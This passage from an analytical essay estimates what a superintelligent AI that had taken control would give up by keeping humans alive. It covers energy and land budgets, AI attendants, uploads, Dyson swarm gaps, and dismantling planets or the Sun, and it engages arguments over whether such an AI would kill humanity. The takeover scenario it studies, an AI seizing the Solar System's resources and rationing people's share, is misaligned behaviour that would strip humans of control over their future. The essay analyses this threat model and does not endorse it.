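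Urban density is different from crowding at home, because a dense city can have spacious flats. Burger, Morrison and colleagues, in *Urban-Rural Happiness Differentials Across the World* (2020), found that city dwellers are happier than country people in most of the world, but that the gap is small or reversed in many rich Western countries. Cities have jobs, hospitals and schools that poor villages lack, which probably explains much of the pattern. Density itself doesn't appear to prevent people from living well. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also assume that people in dense places travel less, which saves energy.

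At 5,000 people per square kilometre, as in many compact European cities, everyone now alive would fit into 1.6 million square kilometres, about the area of Iran, with 200 square metres of city each. Adding 240 square metres of solar farm for energy at the well-being plateau, and 60 to 150 for microbial food, gives 500 to 590 square metres per person. The total is 4.1 to 4.8 million square kilometres, or between 3 and 4 per cent of the land outside Antarctica (own calculation). People could live decently on that much land, but not freely in every sense. They could move within and between cities, but would have no countryside to walk in and nowhere to settle away from other people.

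The AI could choose how much open country to add. Giving each person another 1,000 square metres would take 8.2 million square kilometres, about 6 per cent of the land outside Antarctica (own calculation), and because people would share it, each could roam over far more than their own portion. No research shows how much open country people need, since no population has ever lived entirely without it. These areas also exclude any ecosystems needed to keep the air and climate fit for people. A life with open country is clearly possible on much less land than people use today, but once an AI can use the whole surface, giving up that land is likely to be a bigger sacrifice for it than supplying power to people's homes.

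### The total for everyone alive

| Standard of living | Power per person (W) | 8.2 billion people (TW) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare subsistence, sunlit farms | 100–200 | 0.8–1.6 | 2–4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Bare subsistence, shelter with microbial food | 700–2,400 | 6–20 | 1.5–5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Decent living, sunlit farms | 485–540 | 4.0–4.4 | 1.0–1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Decent living, microbial food | 1,100–2,000 | 9–17 | 2–4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
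| Well-being plateau (75 GJ) | 2,400 | 19 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| US energy use (284 GJ) | 9,000 | 74 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

*Own calculations, using 3.8 × 10²⁶ W for the Sun. The decent living rows count final energy, and the last two count primary energy. The rows with sunlit farms leave out the sunlight that grows the food.*

On a living Earth, raising everyone from subsistence to decent living would take about 2 to 4 terawatts (TW) more power. Raising everyone to the plateau would take about 18 TW more than subsistence, and raising everyone to American energy use would take about 72 TW more. With the world's 19 TW energy system, an AI could give everyone a decent life and keep most of the power, but raising everyone to the plateau would take nearly all of it.

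With a complete Dyson swarm, supplying everyone with as much energy as the average American uses would take only a fifth of a trillionth of the budget, so the differences between the rows of the table would hardly matter to the AI.

### If wants keep rising

All of this assumes that flourishing takes a fixed amount of resources, but people have never stopped at a fixed amount. Annual energy use per person rose from about 5 GJ among foragers to over 20 GJ in 1850 and 80 GJ today, according to Millward-Hopkins and colleagues. Hickel and Sullivan stress that decent living is a minimum, not a limit. REMASS warns that demand beyond decent living could increase the world's need for resources tenfold if past trends of unequal growth continue. If people feel deprived whenever they stop getting richer, an AI that held them at 2.4 kW each would keep them comfortable but not let them flourish.

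This is partly right, but rising consumption doesn't prove rising need. Some of it reflects competition for status, which an AI can't satisfy by giving everyone more, because a bigger house stops conferring status when all the neighbours have one. People also get used to what they have. If they would be no happier at 20 kW than at 5, as the plateau suggests, the AI could leave the extra demand unmet with little harm. But the people in these studies weren't living beside an AI that controlled a star's energy and rationed their share. Knowing how much it was withholding might make an otherwise good life worse, and no survey has tested that.

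A generous fixed allowance would cover most plausible wants. If each person used 90 kW, ten times the current American average, 8.2 billion people would need about 740 TW. This is 0.4 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 2 parts in a trillion of the Sun's output (own calculation). Someone with 90 kW could have a large house, travel constantly and run a workshop, and still have most of the power left.

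Energy use per person has risen by about 0.8 per cent a year since 1850 (own calculation, from 20 to 80 GJ in 170 years). If it kept rising at that rate from the plateau, then after about 1,100 years people would need all the sunlight reaching Earth, and after about 3,700 the Sun's whole output, even if the population never grew (own calculation). An AI that expects to last for billions of years would have to plan for that. Unlike a promise of 90 kW each, a promise to meet every future want could eventually take everything the AI has in the Solar System.

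## How much of the AI's attention would people need?

Homes, farms, hospitals and schools also need somebody to run them. If a custodian AI took on this work, it would diagnose illnesses, teach children, settle disputes, keep water and power flowing, look after forests and fisheries, and plan for the next generation. Each task would take computing power that the AI could otherwise use for its own projects. We can therefore measure its attention by the computing power these tasks take, and convert that into electricity.

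### How much computing matches a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a person. His main method is to estimate how much computing a sufficiently detailed model of the brain's workings would take, and he finds values between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He also takes a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain, but he gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest.

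A third method sets a ceiling using Landauer's principle. Under this principle from physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain runs on roughly 20 W, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second (own calculation).

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His figures assume enough memory and the right software, and a superintelligent AI would presumably have the software.

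### The power one attendant would use

The chip maker NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin processors at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 7 × 10²⁰ at 8-bit precision, which is less exact but often good enough for AI. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, matching it would take 625 W at 16-bit precision or 143 W at 8-bit, including cooling (own calculation).

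Those are peak speeds, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes that chips processing users' requests reach only 5 to 30 per cent of them. This raises the power to between 0.5 and 12.5 kW (own calculation). The figures below use 1 kW, which corresponds to 8-bit arithmetic at 14 per cent of peak speed.

Giving everyone one attendant of human ability, working day and night, would take 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations per second. On machines like today's, that could require 8.2 terawatts (TW), ten times the power that human bodies use and about twice what everything else in a decent life requires.

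| Operations per second per attendant | Power per attendant | Power for 8.2 billion attendants | Attendants that 55 GW could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 W | 0.08 TW | 5.5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kW | 8.2 TW | 55 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kW | 820 TW | 550,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 GW | 8.2 million TW | 55 |

*Own calculations, at 1 kW for 10¹⁵ operations per second. The last column uses the average power of all data centres in 2025.*

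At the middle estimate, today's data centres could provide attendants for 0.7 per cent of people if the AI first replaced all their older chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, data centres built for AI had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, enough for 30 million attendants.

Existing AI systems provide a rough check on the brain estimate. Epoch AI compared the amount of text that OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a person processes when thinking, and with the amount GPT-5 needs for programming jobs that take a person an hour. It estimated that OpenAI had enough computing for about 7 million digital workers (range 400,000 to 300 million). If each worker needed the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same computing would run only about 350,000 workers for an eight-hour day (own calculation). On the tasks they could do, the models needed about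 a twentieth of the computing that the brain estimate implies. But they couldn't do everything a human worker does, so this is better evidence about routine work than about caring for a person.

Answering questions takes very little energy. A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone asked 100 such questions a day, the replies would take an average of 2.5 W per person, or about 20 GW in total (own calculation). The IEA warns that tasks in which an AI reasons at length or acts on its own can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Ten tasks a day at a thousand times the chatbot's energy would average 250 W per person.

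### How much attention people would use

Few people would need an attendant all day. The following allowance is fairly generous.

| Work | Assumed attention | Average power per person |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A private tutor for 6 hours a day, during 14 years of a 75-year life | 47 W |
| Medicine | 2 hours a week for each person | 12 W |
| Disputes and administration | 1 hour a week for each person | 6 W |
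| Infrastructure, farms and ecosystems | One attendant, day and night, for every 50 people | 20 W |
| Long-term planning | One attendant, day and night, for every 1,000 people | 1 W |
| **Total** | **About a twelfth of an attendant** | **86 W** |

*Own calculations from the author's own assumptions, at 1 kW per attendant.*

For everyone alive, this comes to 0.7 TW, slightly less than the energy in their food. Today's data centres would cover only about 640 million people, or 8 per cent.

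Human carers could lower the total further. The AI already has to make sure people eat, and a human teacher's brain needs no power beyond that food. Many people also enjoy teaching and nursing, and would lose something if machines took over. A sealed shelter might require more of the AI's attention than a free town, because the AI would have to keep the air system working and watch for people who might harm themselves. Moving people from bare subsistence to flourishing may therefore take little extra attention, or even save some.

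Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. A commenter on the essay points out that a more capable AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. Besides guarding against human resistance, which is a separate task from care, these machines could look after people and run the local infrastructure. The commenter thinks they would use little energy compared with people's own metabolism. That isn't true with today's hardware, on which even one attendant of human ability uses ten times as much power as a human body.

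Better hardware would reduce the power an attendant needs. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency has doubled about every two years. At that rate, an attendant would use no more power than a human body after about seven years (own calculation).

Software is improving faster. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. Neither trend can continue forever, but a superintelligent AI would probably find savings that human engineers have missed.

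### Attention from a Sun-powered AI

Landauer's principle also gives some idea of how far hardware could improve. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An attendant running on 1 kW uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 350 million times that minimum. Ordinary computers can't reach this minimum for a whole arithmetic operation, because each one consists of many simpler steps that erase bits.

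Suppose a mature AI could perform an operation using 100,000 times the minimum energy. It would be about 3,500 times as efficient as the attendant on 1 kW, which would take 24 years to reach if efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year (own calculation). A Dyson swarm using all the Sun's light could then perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Giving each person a full-time attendant would use about 10⁻¹⁷ of that capacity, or roughly three times that share if the swarm lost two-thirds of the light's energy when turning it into electricity. Each attendant would run on about 0.3 W, so the commenter's comparison with human metabolism would then be right.

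The exact efficiency hardly matters at this stage. If the AI never improved on 1 kW per attendant, the share would still be only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if each person needed as much computing as a thousand human brains, the share would be 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at today's efficiency (own calculations).

### Running people as software

An AI could also scan people's brains and run them as software, which is known as uploading. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, an upload would use 1 kW on today's machines. That is about as much as a person needs in a shelter with microbial food, and several times as much as a person fed by sunlit farms needs. Uploading would save power only with better hardware. At the efficiency assumed for the Dyson swarm, an upload would use less than a three-hundredth of the power of a human body.

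Copying a particular person may also be harder than matching human ability. Carlsmith estimated what a computer needs to do the brain's tasks, which doesn't require reproducing anyone's memories or personality. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the connections between neurons. The fast memory in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre could hold four people at that level of detail, which works out to 24 megawatts each (own calculation). Cheaper storage would reduce this greatly, but an upload would still have to use its memories to think. Attendants avoid much of this problem because, unlike people, thousands of them can share one trained model.

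Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* ranks outcomes from uploads through physical survival to a preserved Earth, and gives rough figures for the two ends. Uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's long-run resources, or less, and even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth.

A trillionth is still far more than the electricity for uploads would require. A commenter on the essay says that most of the loss would come from the time the AI spent gathering and scanning people, and that housing them in shelters would cause a similar delay. Giving humanity a star permanently would take much less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources in all the galaxies. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how much each option slows the AI down.

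Another commenter argues that human bodies waste matter that could serve as computers. The commenter allows each person 8,000 kg of matter and assumes that a kilogram could perform 10³⁵ operations per second, so each second of a person's life would displace about 10³⁹ operations. But computing also takes power. Even if each operation erased only one bit and used the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, the Sun could power only 1.3 × 10¹² kg of such material, and Mercury alone has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kg (own calculation). An AI in the Solar System would run out of power long before it needed the matter in people's bodies. Computers that avoid erasing bits could escape this limit, though nobody knows how to build them at that scale.

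People also disagree about whether uploading counts as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. One commenter thinks most informed people would choose uploading if it gave them a far higher standard of living, but doubts that this counts as real consent when the alternatives are so poor. Another expects that many people, especially religious ones, would fear uploading more than death. Soares says in his replies under *But why would the AI kill us?* that he doesn't count an optimised imitation of humanity as survival. If these critics are right, uploading wouldn't be a way to keep people alive with fewer resources.

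### Would the AI get round to it?

An AI might have plenty of computing power and still neglect people because they mattered so little to it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, however cheap those are. Somebody has to notice the task, find staff and check the results, and this effort can outweigh the benefit. He thinks it is plausible that an AI would want to keep humans alive and never get round to it, but unlikely, because an AI already running a huge industrial expansion might be better than human organisations at handling small extra jobs.

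The figures above support his view once the AI has a Dyson swarm. A trillionth of the swarm's computing would match 10¹⁵ human brains, more than 100,000 for each living person (own calculation). A company with 1,000 employees can't assign so small a share of its staff to a minor project, but the AI could give even a very minor goal the equivalent of a large permanent staff.

One commenter objects that an AI that slightly favours preserving the Earth might do so if it took only one step, but a long plan would give it many chances to switch to something it values more. If it had a 99 per cent chance of staying with the plan at each step, it would complete a plan of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts (own calculation). This assumes that the AI reconsiders the plan at every step. It could instead decide once and hand the job to a subsystem with its own resources and no other purpose,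 much as people set up charitable trusts. Setting up the subsystem would take some planning, but the AI would not have to make a new decision for every repair and every school.

Another commenter suggests that humans might be one of an enormous number of equally minor goals. A shortage of computing alone wouldn't force the AI to drop any of those goals. A billion goals that each took as much computing as attendants for everyone would use about a hundred-millionth of the swarm's capacity (own calculation).

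Neglect is more likely early on. A trillionth of the computing in today's data centres would run less than a ten-thousandth of one attendant, so an AI that gave people only that share could hardly think about them. Yet this is when it would have to decide where to build and whether to protect the air and oceans. A plan for everyone's housing, food and health that took a million years of expert work would use all of today's data-centre power for about a week, at 1 kW per expert (own calculation). The AI could do this work more slowly, but it would have to finish the most urgent parts before its factories made the Earth unlivable.

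## What would the AI give up in sunlight and matter by keeping Earth habitable?

An AI that moved its factories into space could leave the Earth's surface alone and still ruin the climate by collecting sunlight before it reached the planet. It might also want the Earth's rock and metal. To keep the planet habitable, it would have to give up some of that sunlight and matter, and how much depends heavily on how it builds its solar collectors.

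### The light that lands on Earth

Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. The planet blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and at its distance d from the Sun the light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the fraction is (R/2d)².

Human bodies use about one part in 200,000 of that power, and even at the well-being plateau everyone combined would use one part in 9,000 (own calculation). Nearly all the light warms the ground and oceans, evaporates water, drives the winds and grows plants, most of which nobody eats. An AI that keeps a living Earth has therefore already given up almost all of this sunlight, and the energy people need to live well adds about a hundredth of one per cent to that.

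The AI couldn't save much sunlight by sending Earth less of it. A planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so dimming the Sun by 1 per cent would cool Earth by about 0.7 K, before counting effects such as spreading ice (own calculation).

Yudkowsky estimates that an AI leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm for Earth would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its sunlight, the fraction that Earth intercepts. But that figure counts only the light that lands on Earth, and a hole has to let through much more.

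### How big the gap has to be

Suppose the swarm surrounds the Sun at Mercury's distance, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If the Sun were a point, a hole that moved with Earth would need to be only as big as Earth appears from the Sun, and Yudkowsky's figure would be right. A fixed hole would have to cover every position Earth passes through in a year, so it would be a band around the whole swarm, as wide as Earth appears from the Sun. The band would cover R/d of the sphere, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure (own calculation).

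The Sun, however, is 109 times as wide as Earth, and the light from its whole face reaches us through a long cone with its tip cut off, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At Mercury's distance, 39 per cent of the way from the Sun to Earth, the cone's radius is 61 per cent of the Sun's radius plus 39 per cent of Earth's, or 429,000 km. A moving gap of that radius covers 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a fixed band as wide as the gap covers 0.74 per cent of it (own calculations).

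| Gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | Share of the Sun's output let through | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gap, Sun treated as a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Moving gap, full solar disc | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Fixed band, Sun treated as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Fixed band, full solar disc | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

*Own calculations, using 3.8 × 10²⁶ W for the Sun.*

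The smallest gap in the table would be useless, because people on Earth would see only a tiny patch of the Sun through it and the planet would get about a thirty-thousandth of its normal light (own calculation). Mirrors around the edge couldn't make up the difference efficiently. No mirror can make sunlight brighter than the Sun's own surface, so a beam reflected from Mercury's distance would be more than 2 million km across when it reached Earth, which is less than 13,000 km wide (own calculation).

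The usual figure for lost sunlight is too low by a factor of 30,000 for a moving gap and 16 million for a fixed band. The fixed band would lose 0.7 per cent of the Sun's output, which is not obviously negligible, since it is more than a hundred billion times the power humanity uses. But the AI has ways to avoid most of that loss.

### Getting the lost light back

Only one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through a moving gap hits Earth. A second layer of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch the rest. This outer layer wouldn't need a gap, because sunlight would reach Earth first. With both layers, the only sunlight the AI could not collect would be the fraction that Earth blocks, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, plus whatever passed between collectors.

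For a fixed band, the outer layer would have to be large. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the light from the band would have spread over 1.7 per cent of the sphere. A ring that caught all of it would need nearly half as much collecting area as the entire inner swarm, and each square metre would gather about a sixtieth as much light as one at Mercury's distance (own calculation). The ring would therefore be worth building only once the inner swarm was complete and there was nowhere better to put new collectors.

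A gap in the collectors that moves with Earth would lose so little sunlight that a second layer might never be worthwhile. But *If Anyone Builds It* points out that such a gap is hard to arrange, because collectors orbiting closer to the Sun than Earth move faster than Earth does and would keep drifting into it.

The collectors could turn edge-on while they crossed the path of sunlight to Earth. If the swarm covered the sphere evenly, each collector would lose an average of seven minutes of work a year. In practice, it would make one crossing of about four hours every 30 years or so (own calculation). Making every collector able to turn would add some weight and machinery, but the AI would need most of this anyway to keep them pointing at the Sun.

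A permanently empty band is harder to arrange than a moving gap. The plane of any ordinary orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun's centre, so every such orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, the ecliptic. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes an alternative in which the pressure of sunlight pushes reflectors out of their natural paths so that they circle in parallel planes, stacked above one another. The paper suggests this as a way to prevent collisions, but it would also let the AI leave the planes nearest the ecliptic empty. The reflectors would have to be extremely light, because near the poles of the swarm sunlight would have to support their whole weight. It can do that only if they weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre (own calculation), compared with 3.9 kilograms for Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors.

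Any swarm this dense would need constant steering, with or without a gap. *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that planets and uneven heating would gradually disturb the collectors' orbits, and that the innermost Solar System looks hostile to swarms of small, grain-like elements, though large bodies might do better there. *Dust to Dust* (2026) adds that an abandoned swarm eventually destroys itself. An AI that wanted its swarm to last would therefore have to track and move its collectors anyway, and keeping them out of Earth's light would only add one instruction to the same system. If some collectors broke down and drifted across the gap, Earth would dim gradually, losing up to 1 per cent of its sunlight if 1 per cent of the collectors failed.

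### Heat from collectors nearer the Sun

Collectors also give off infrared radiation, because nearly all the energy they catch eventually becomes waste heat that has to be radiated away. As *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) explains, a complete sphere around a star emits as much power as the star, but at a much lower temperature. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the sphere would be at about 630 K (own calculation).

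If the AI left no gap in the swarm, Earth would go dark but wouldn't necessarily freeze. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful work. If the other two-thirds left the swarm as infrared in all directions, Earth would radiate at an average of 252 K, close to today's 255 K (own calculation; the surface is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat). Plants wouldn't grow, because they can't use infrared for photosynthesis.

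With a gap in the swarm, Earth would get its normal sunlight plus the swarm's infrared. On the same assumptions, it would warm by about 46 K, or by 63 K if the swarm turned all its energy into heat on the spot, before counting further warming from extra water vapour (own calculations). *If Anyone Builds It* warns that this infrared would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

Aiming the waste heat away from Earth looks feasible. A flat radiator emits almost nothing in the direction of its edge, so the AI could keep every radiator edge-on to Earth and let the heat escape to either side. Some of it would scatter off neighbouring collectors, but the extra warming would stay within about 1 K as long as less than about 1 per cent of the normal infrared reached the planet (own calculation).

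The AI could also put a shade near Earth. Attack of the Fanboy's *Can moving Earth's orbit save it from the expanding Sun?* reports a proposal by Gabriel Harry, an independent researcher, to protect Earth from the ageing Sun with a shield 700,000 km wide just beyond the Moon's orbit. The shield would be aluminium a tenth of a millimetre thick and cover 70 degrees of the sky. A swarm at Mercury's distance would appear only 46 degrees across from Earth, so the same shield could block its heat, with a hole about 17,000 km wide in the middle to let sunlight through (own calculations).

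The aluminium would weigh about 10¹⁷ kg, less than a millionth of Mercury's mass (own calculation). Harry would secure the shield with a carbon cable anchored to a counterweight at L1, the point between Earth and the Sun where gravitational forces balance. The 2 million km of cable would use 40 per cent of the material in the dwarf planet Ceres, or about a thousandth of Mercury's mass (own calculation). The shield would be a minor project for an AI that was already taking planets apart.

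### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

The best-known result on this problem is less encouraging. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concluded that life on Earth could continue only if a swarm of solar cells lay outside Earth's orbit. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains that a smaller swarm would either overheat its cells or block too much of Earth's sunlight. It also reports that a large, complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 K.

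Peters's compromise is a partial sphere around the Sun at 2.13 times Earth's distance. It would convert 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. On these numbers, keeping Earth habitable might seem to deprive the AI of 96 per cent of the Sun's energy.

Most of that loss has other causes. pv magazine reports that the partial sphere covers 22 per cent of the sky around the Sun, so 78 per cent of the light passes between the collectors. The cells turn about 18 per cent of the light they catch into electricity (own calculation: 4 divided by 22). A complete sphere with the same cells would therefore generate about 18 per cent of the Sun's power, which is the right figure to compare with Peters's 4 per cent.

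The supply of silicon also limits the design. The partial sphere would use 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, equivalent to 40 per cent of Mercury's mass. Spread over the area pv magazine describes, that silicon would form a layer 0.2 mm thick, about as thick as the wafers in ordinary solar panels (own calculation). Cells a tenth as thick would cover ten times the area with the same silicon, so an AI with better manufacturing would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of material.

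The heat limit depends on the outer swarm's distance from the Sun. The swarm emits infrared inward, which builds up until as much escapes as the swarm puts in. If Earth were a perfectly black ball, sunlight alone would hold it at 278 K. Inside a complete sphere just beyond Earth's orbit, it would reach 416 K, which is 138 K warmer, so the 140 K figure probably describes a sphere of about this size. A complete sphere at 2.13 AU would add 48 K, and one at 10 AU, a little beyond Saturn, would add less than 3 K (own calculations). But at 10 AU, a sphere of cells as thick as Peters's would need twice Earth's mass in silicon.

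According to pv magazine, Peters pairs solar cells that absorb only part of the light with a black outer surface that cools them by radiating heat into space. The AI could go further by coating the inner faces with a material that absorbs visible light but emits little infrared, as makers of solar water heaters already do. If the inner faces emitted 5 per cent as much heat as a black surface, the AI could cover half of the sphere at 2.13 AU while warming Earth by less than 3 K. That would raise the harvest from 4 to about 9 per cent of the Sun's power (own calculation).

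Coatings that emit little infrared stop helping as the sphere closes, because they also absorb little. In a completely closed sphere, the infrared reflects back and forth until the inside is as hot as the walls, whatever their coating.

The AI could collect more of the Sun's power if it put a filter in front of Earth. The light that plants use carries only about two-fifths of the Sun's energy. If a sunshade let that through and blocked the rest, Earth could take in about 140 W per square metre of infrared from the swarm and keep its present average temperature. A complete sphere at about 3 AU would supply roughly that much. It would generate 18 per cent of the Sun's power, more than four times Peters's figure, but with nine times the collecting area (own calculations). The climate would still change, since infrared from every direction would warm the night side and the poles as much as the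 tropics. Nobody appears to have modelled how this would affect winds and rainfall.

These limits all apply to collectors that surround Earth. Heat from a swarm inside Earth's orbit passes the planet once and doesn't build up around it. Solar cells work poorly at 630 K, which is one of Peters's reasons for going further out. But Armstrong and Sandberg favour mirrors that feed heat engines, which can run much hotter. An AI that needed cool computers could place some of them far outside Earth's orbit and keep most of its collectors near the Sun. Peters's 4 per cent is therefore better read as a limit on one kind of swarm than as a limit on any AI that keeps Earth habitable. The ring that recovers light from a fixed band would cover less than 2 per cent of a full sphere, and would warm Earth by about 0.2 K if warming rises in proportion to coverage (own calculation).

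### Earth as raw material

Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg. It makes up half the mass of the four rocky planets and 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets, and it has three millionths of the mass of the Sun (own calculations). Sparing Earth therefore means giving up a much larger share of the available matter if the AI can mine only rocky planets than if it can also mine Jupiter or the Sun.

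Taking Earth apart against its own gravity would also require about 2.2 × 10³² J, or the Sun's entire output for a week (own calculation, assuming uniform density). Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their collectors deliver a third of the sunlight to the mine and that a tenth of this goes into lifting material. At that efficiency, taking Earth apart would use about seven months of the Sun's output, compared with less than two days' output for Mercury (own calculations). Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about 63 megajoules, compared with nine for Mercury.

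Mercury alone would supply enough material for the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and allow five years for each round of mining and building. Growth is exponential, so most of the material leaves the planet in the last four of the project's 31 years. If the AI left no gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, people there would notice little change in the Sun for over two decades and then lose its light within a few years.

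*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, raises a serious objection to this schedule. If the swarm sent all the Sun's power to Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away, but rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and no known material stays solid above about 4,000 K. If the mine released as much heat as the energy it used to lift material, dismantling the whole planet would take about 850 years with the surface at 2,000 K and 50 years at 4,000 K (own calculation). Armstrong and Sandberg's mine would be less efficient, so it would take longer.

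Mining Earth as well would be much slower, because Earth has only seven times Mercury's surface to cool it and taking it apart needs more than a hundred times the energy. With the surface at 2,000 K, the work would take some 15,000 years (own calculation). The week of sunlight is a fair estimate of the energy needed, but the work would take much longer than a week unless the AI found a way to carry the heat off the planet.

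The better answer is to use less of Mercury, as thequantummilkman also suggests. Half the planet's mass would make the mirrors half a millimetre thick, which is far thicker than necessary. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiff struts. Covering the whole sphere with iron film that thin would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, a thousandth of Mercury. If the struts weighed nine times as much as the film, the AI would need 1 per cent of the planet, which it could lift in about 14 years with the surface at 2,000 K (own calculations). The asteroid belt alone, at 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, holds almost enough material for this swarm.

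Probes to other galaxies would also use little material. In Armstrong and Sandberg's heaviest version with a small payload, the AI sends two 15-tonne fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies. Together the probes weigh 2.3 × 10¹³ kg, as much as a cube of rock about 2 km on a side (own calculation).

Earth's matter would be worth more to an AI that valued matter for its own sake. Such an AI might want to build computers that run on very little power, or to store as much mass as possible for later. It would care about the exact share it gave up, and at first Earth would be half the rock within easy reach. Jupiter is 318 times as heavy as Earth but is mostly hydrogen and helium, so it could not replace Earth kilogram for kilogram as a source of silicon or iron. The Sun is the largest store of heavier elements. They make up little more than 1 per cent of its mass, but together weigh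 over 4,000 times as much as Earth (own calculation).

### If the AI takes the Sun apart

An AI might alter the Sun. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions proposals to lift matter out of the star and fuse it in power plants. The Sun will use only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant, and it radiates the energy whether or not anyone needs it. An AI that planned for the very long term could save the remaining hydrogen and fuse it as needed.

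Earth would then need artificial light, which would use less of the AI's resources than leaving a gap in a swarm. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ J, so replacing all of Earth's sunlight would use 270 kg of hydrogen a second at perfect efficiency, or 1,100 kg if power plants and lamps wasted three-quarters of the energy. Over a billion years, the higher rate would add up to 3.4 × 10¹⁹ kg, less than two parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass (own calculations). Unlike the Sun, a laser can send nearly all its light to a target as small as Earth, and the AI could leave out wavelengths that the planet doesn't need.

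Harry's proposal includes a version of this. As Attack of the Fanboy describes it, fusion reactors deep in Jupiter's atmosphere would power lasers, and relay stations would pass the light on to Earth. The aim is to keep Earth habitable for up to 9.1 billion years. The natural Sun is slowly brightening and will boil the oceans in about one billion years. People who wanted a long future on Earth might therefore do better under an AI that replaced the Sun than under one that left it alone, provided that the AI kept the lasers running. Until the oceans boil, the natural Sun would light Earth without any maintenance.

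If the AI gradually moved half of the Sun's mass out beyond the planets, Earth would also drift to twice its present distance from the Sun (own calculation). Artificial light could keep the planet warm, but the AI would have to keep other bodies out of Earth's path.

The greater danger to Earth is the heat from pulling the Sun apart. This would take something like 3 × 10⁴¹ J, after allowing for the heat the Sun's gas already contains. That is as much energy as the Sun now emits in 25 million years. To finish in 10,000 years, the AI would have to fuse hydrogen about 2,500 times as fast as the Sun does. If 1 per cent of that power escaped as heat in all directions, Earth would receive 25 times as much energy as it now gets from the Sun (own calculations). The AI would have to shield the planet so well that only a few parts in a million got through, move it far away, or spread the work over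 millions of years.

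## How much would sparing Earth delay the AI's expansion?

An AI with a complete Dyson swarm could leave Earth alone and lose almost none of its power. But it would start with factories, mines and power stations on Earth, and keeping the planet habitable would limit how large these could grow. If that limit slowed the AI, everything it built afterwards would come later, including its probes to other galaxies.

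### Why the early years matter most

The AI's industry on Earth would compete with people for land, cooling and air. Solar farms would cover fields and forests, power stations would heat rivers and seas, and mines and smelters would pollute the air. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that these by-products of rapid industrialisation matter much more than the Dyson sphere.

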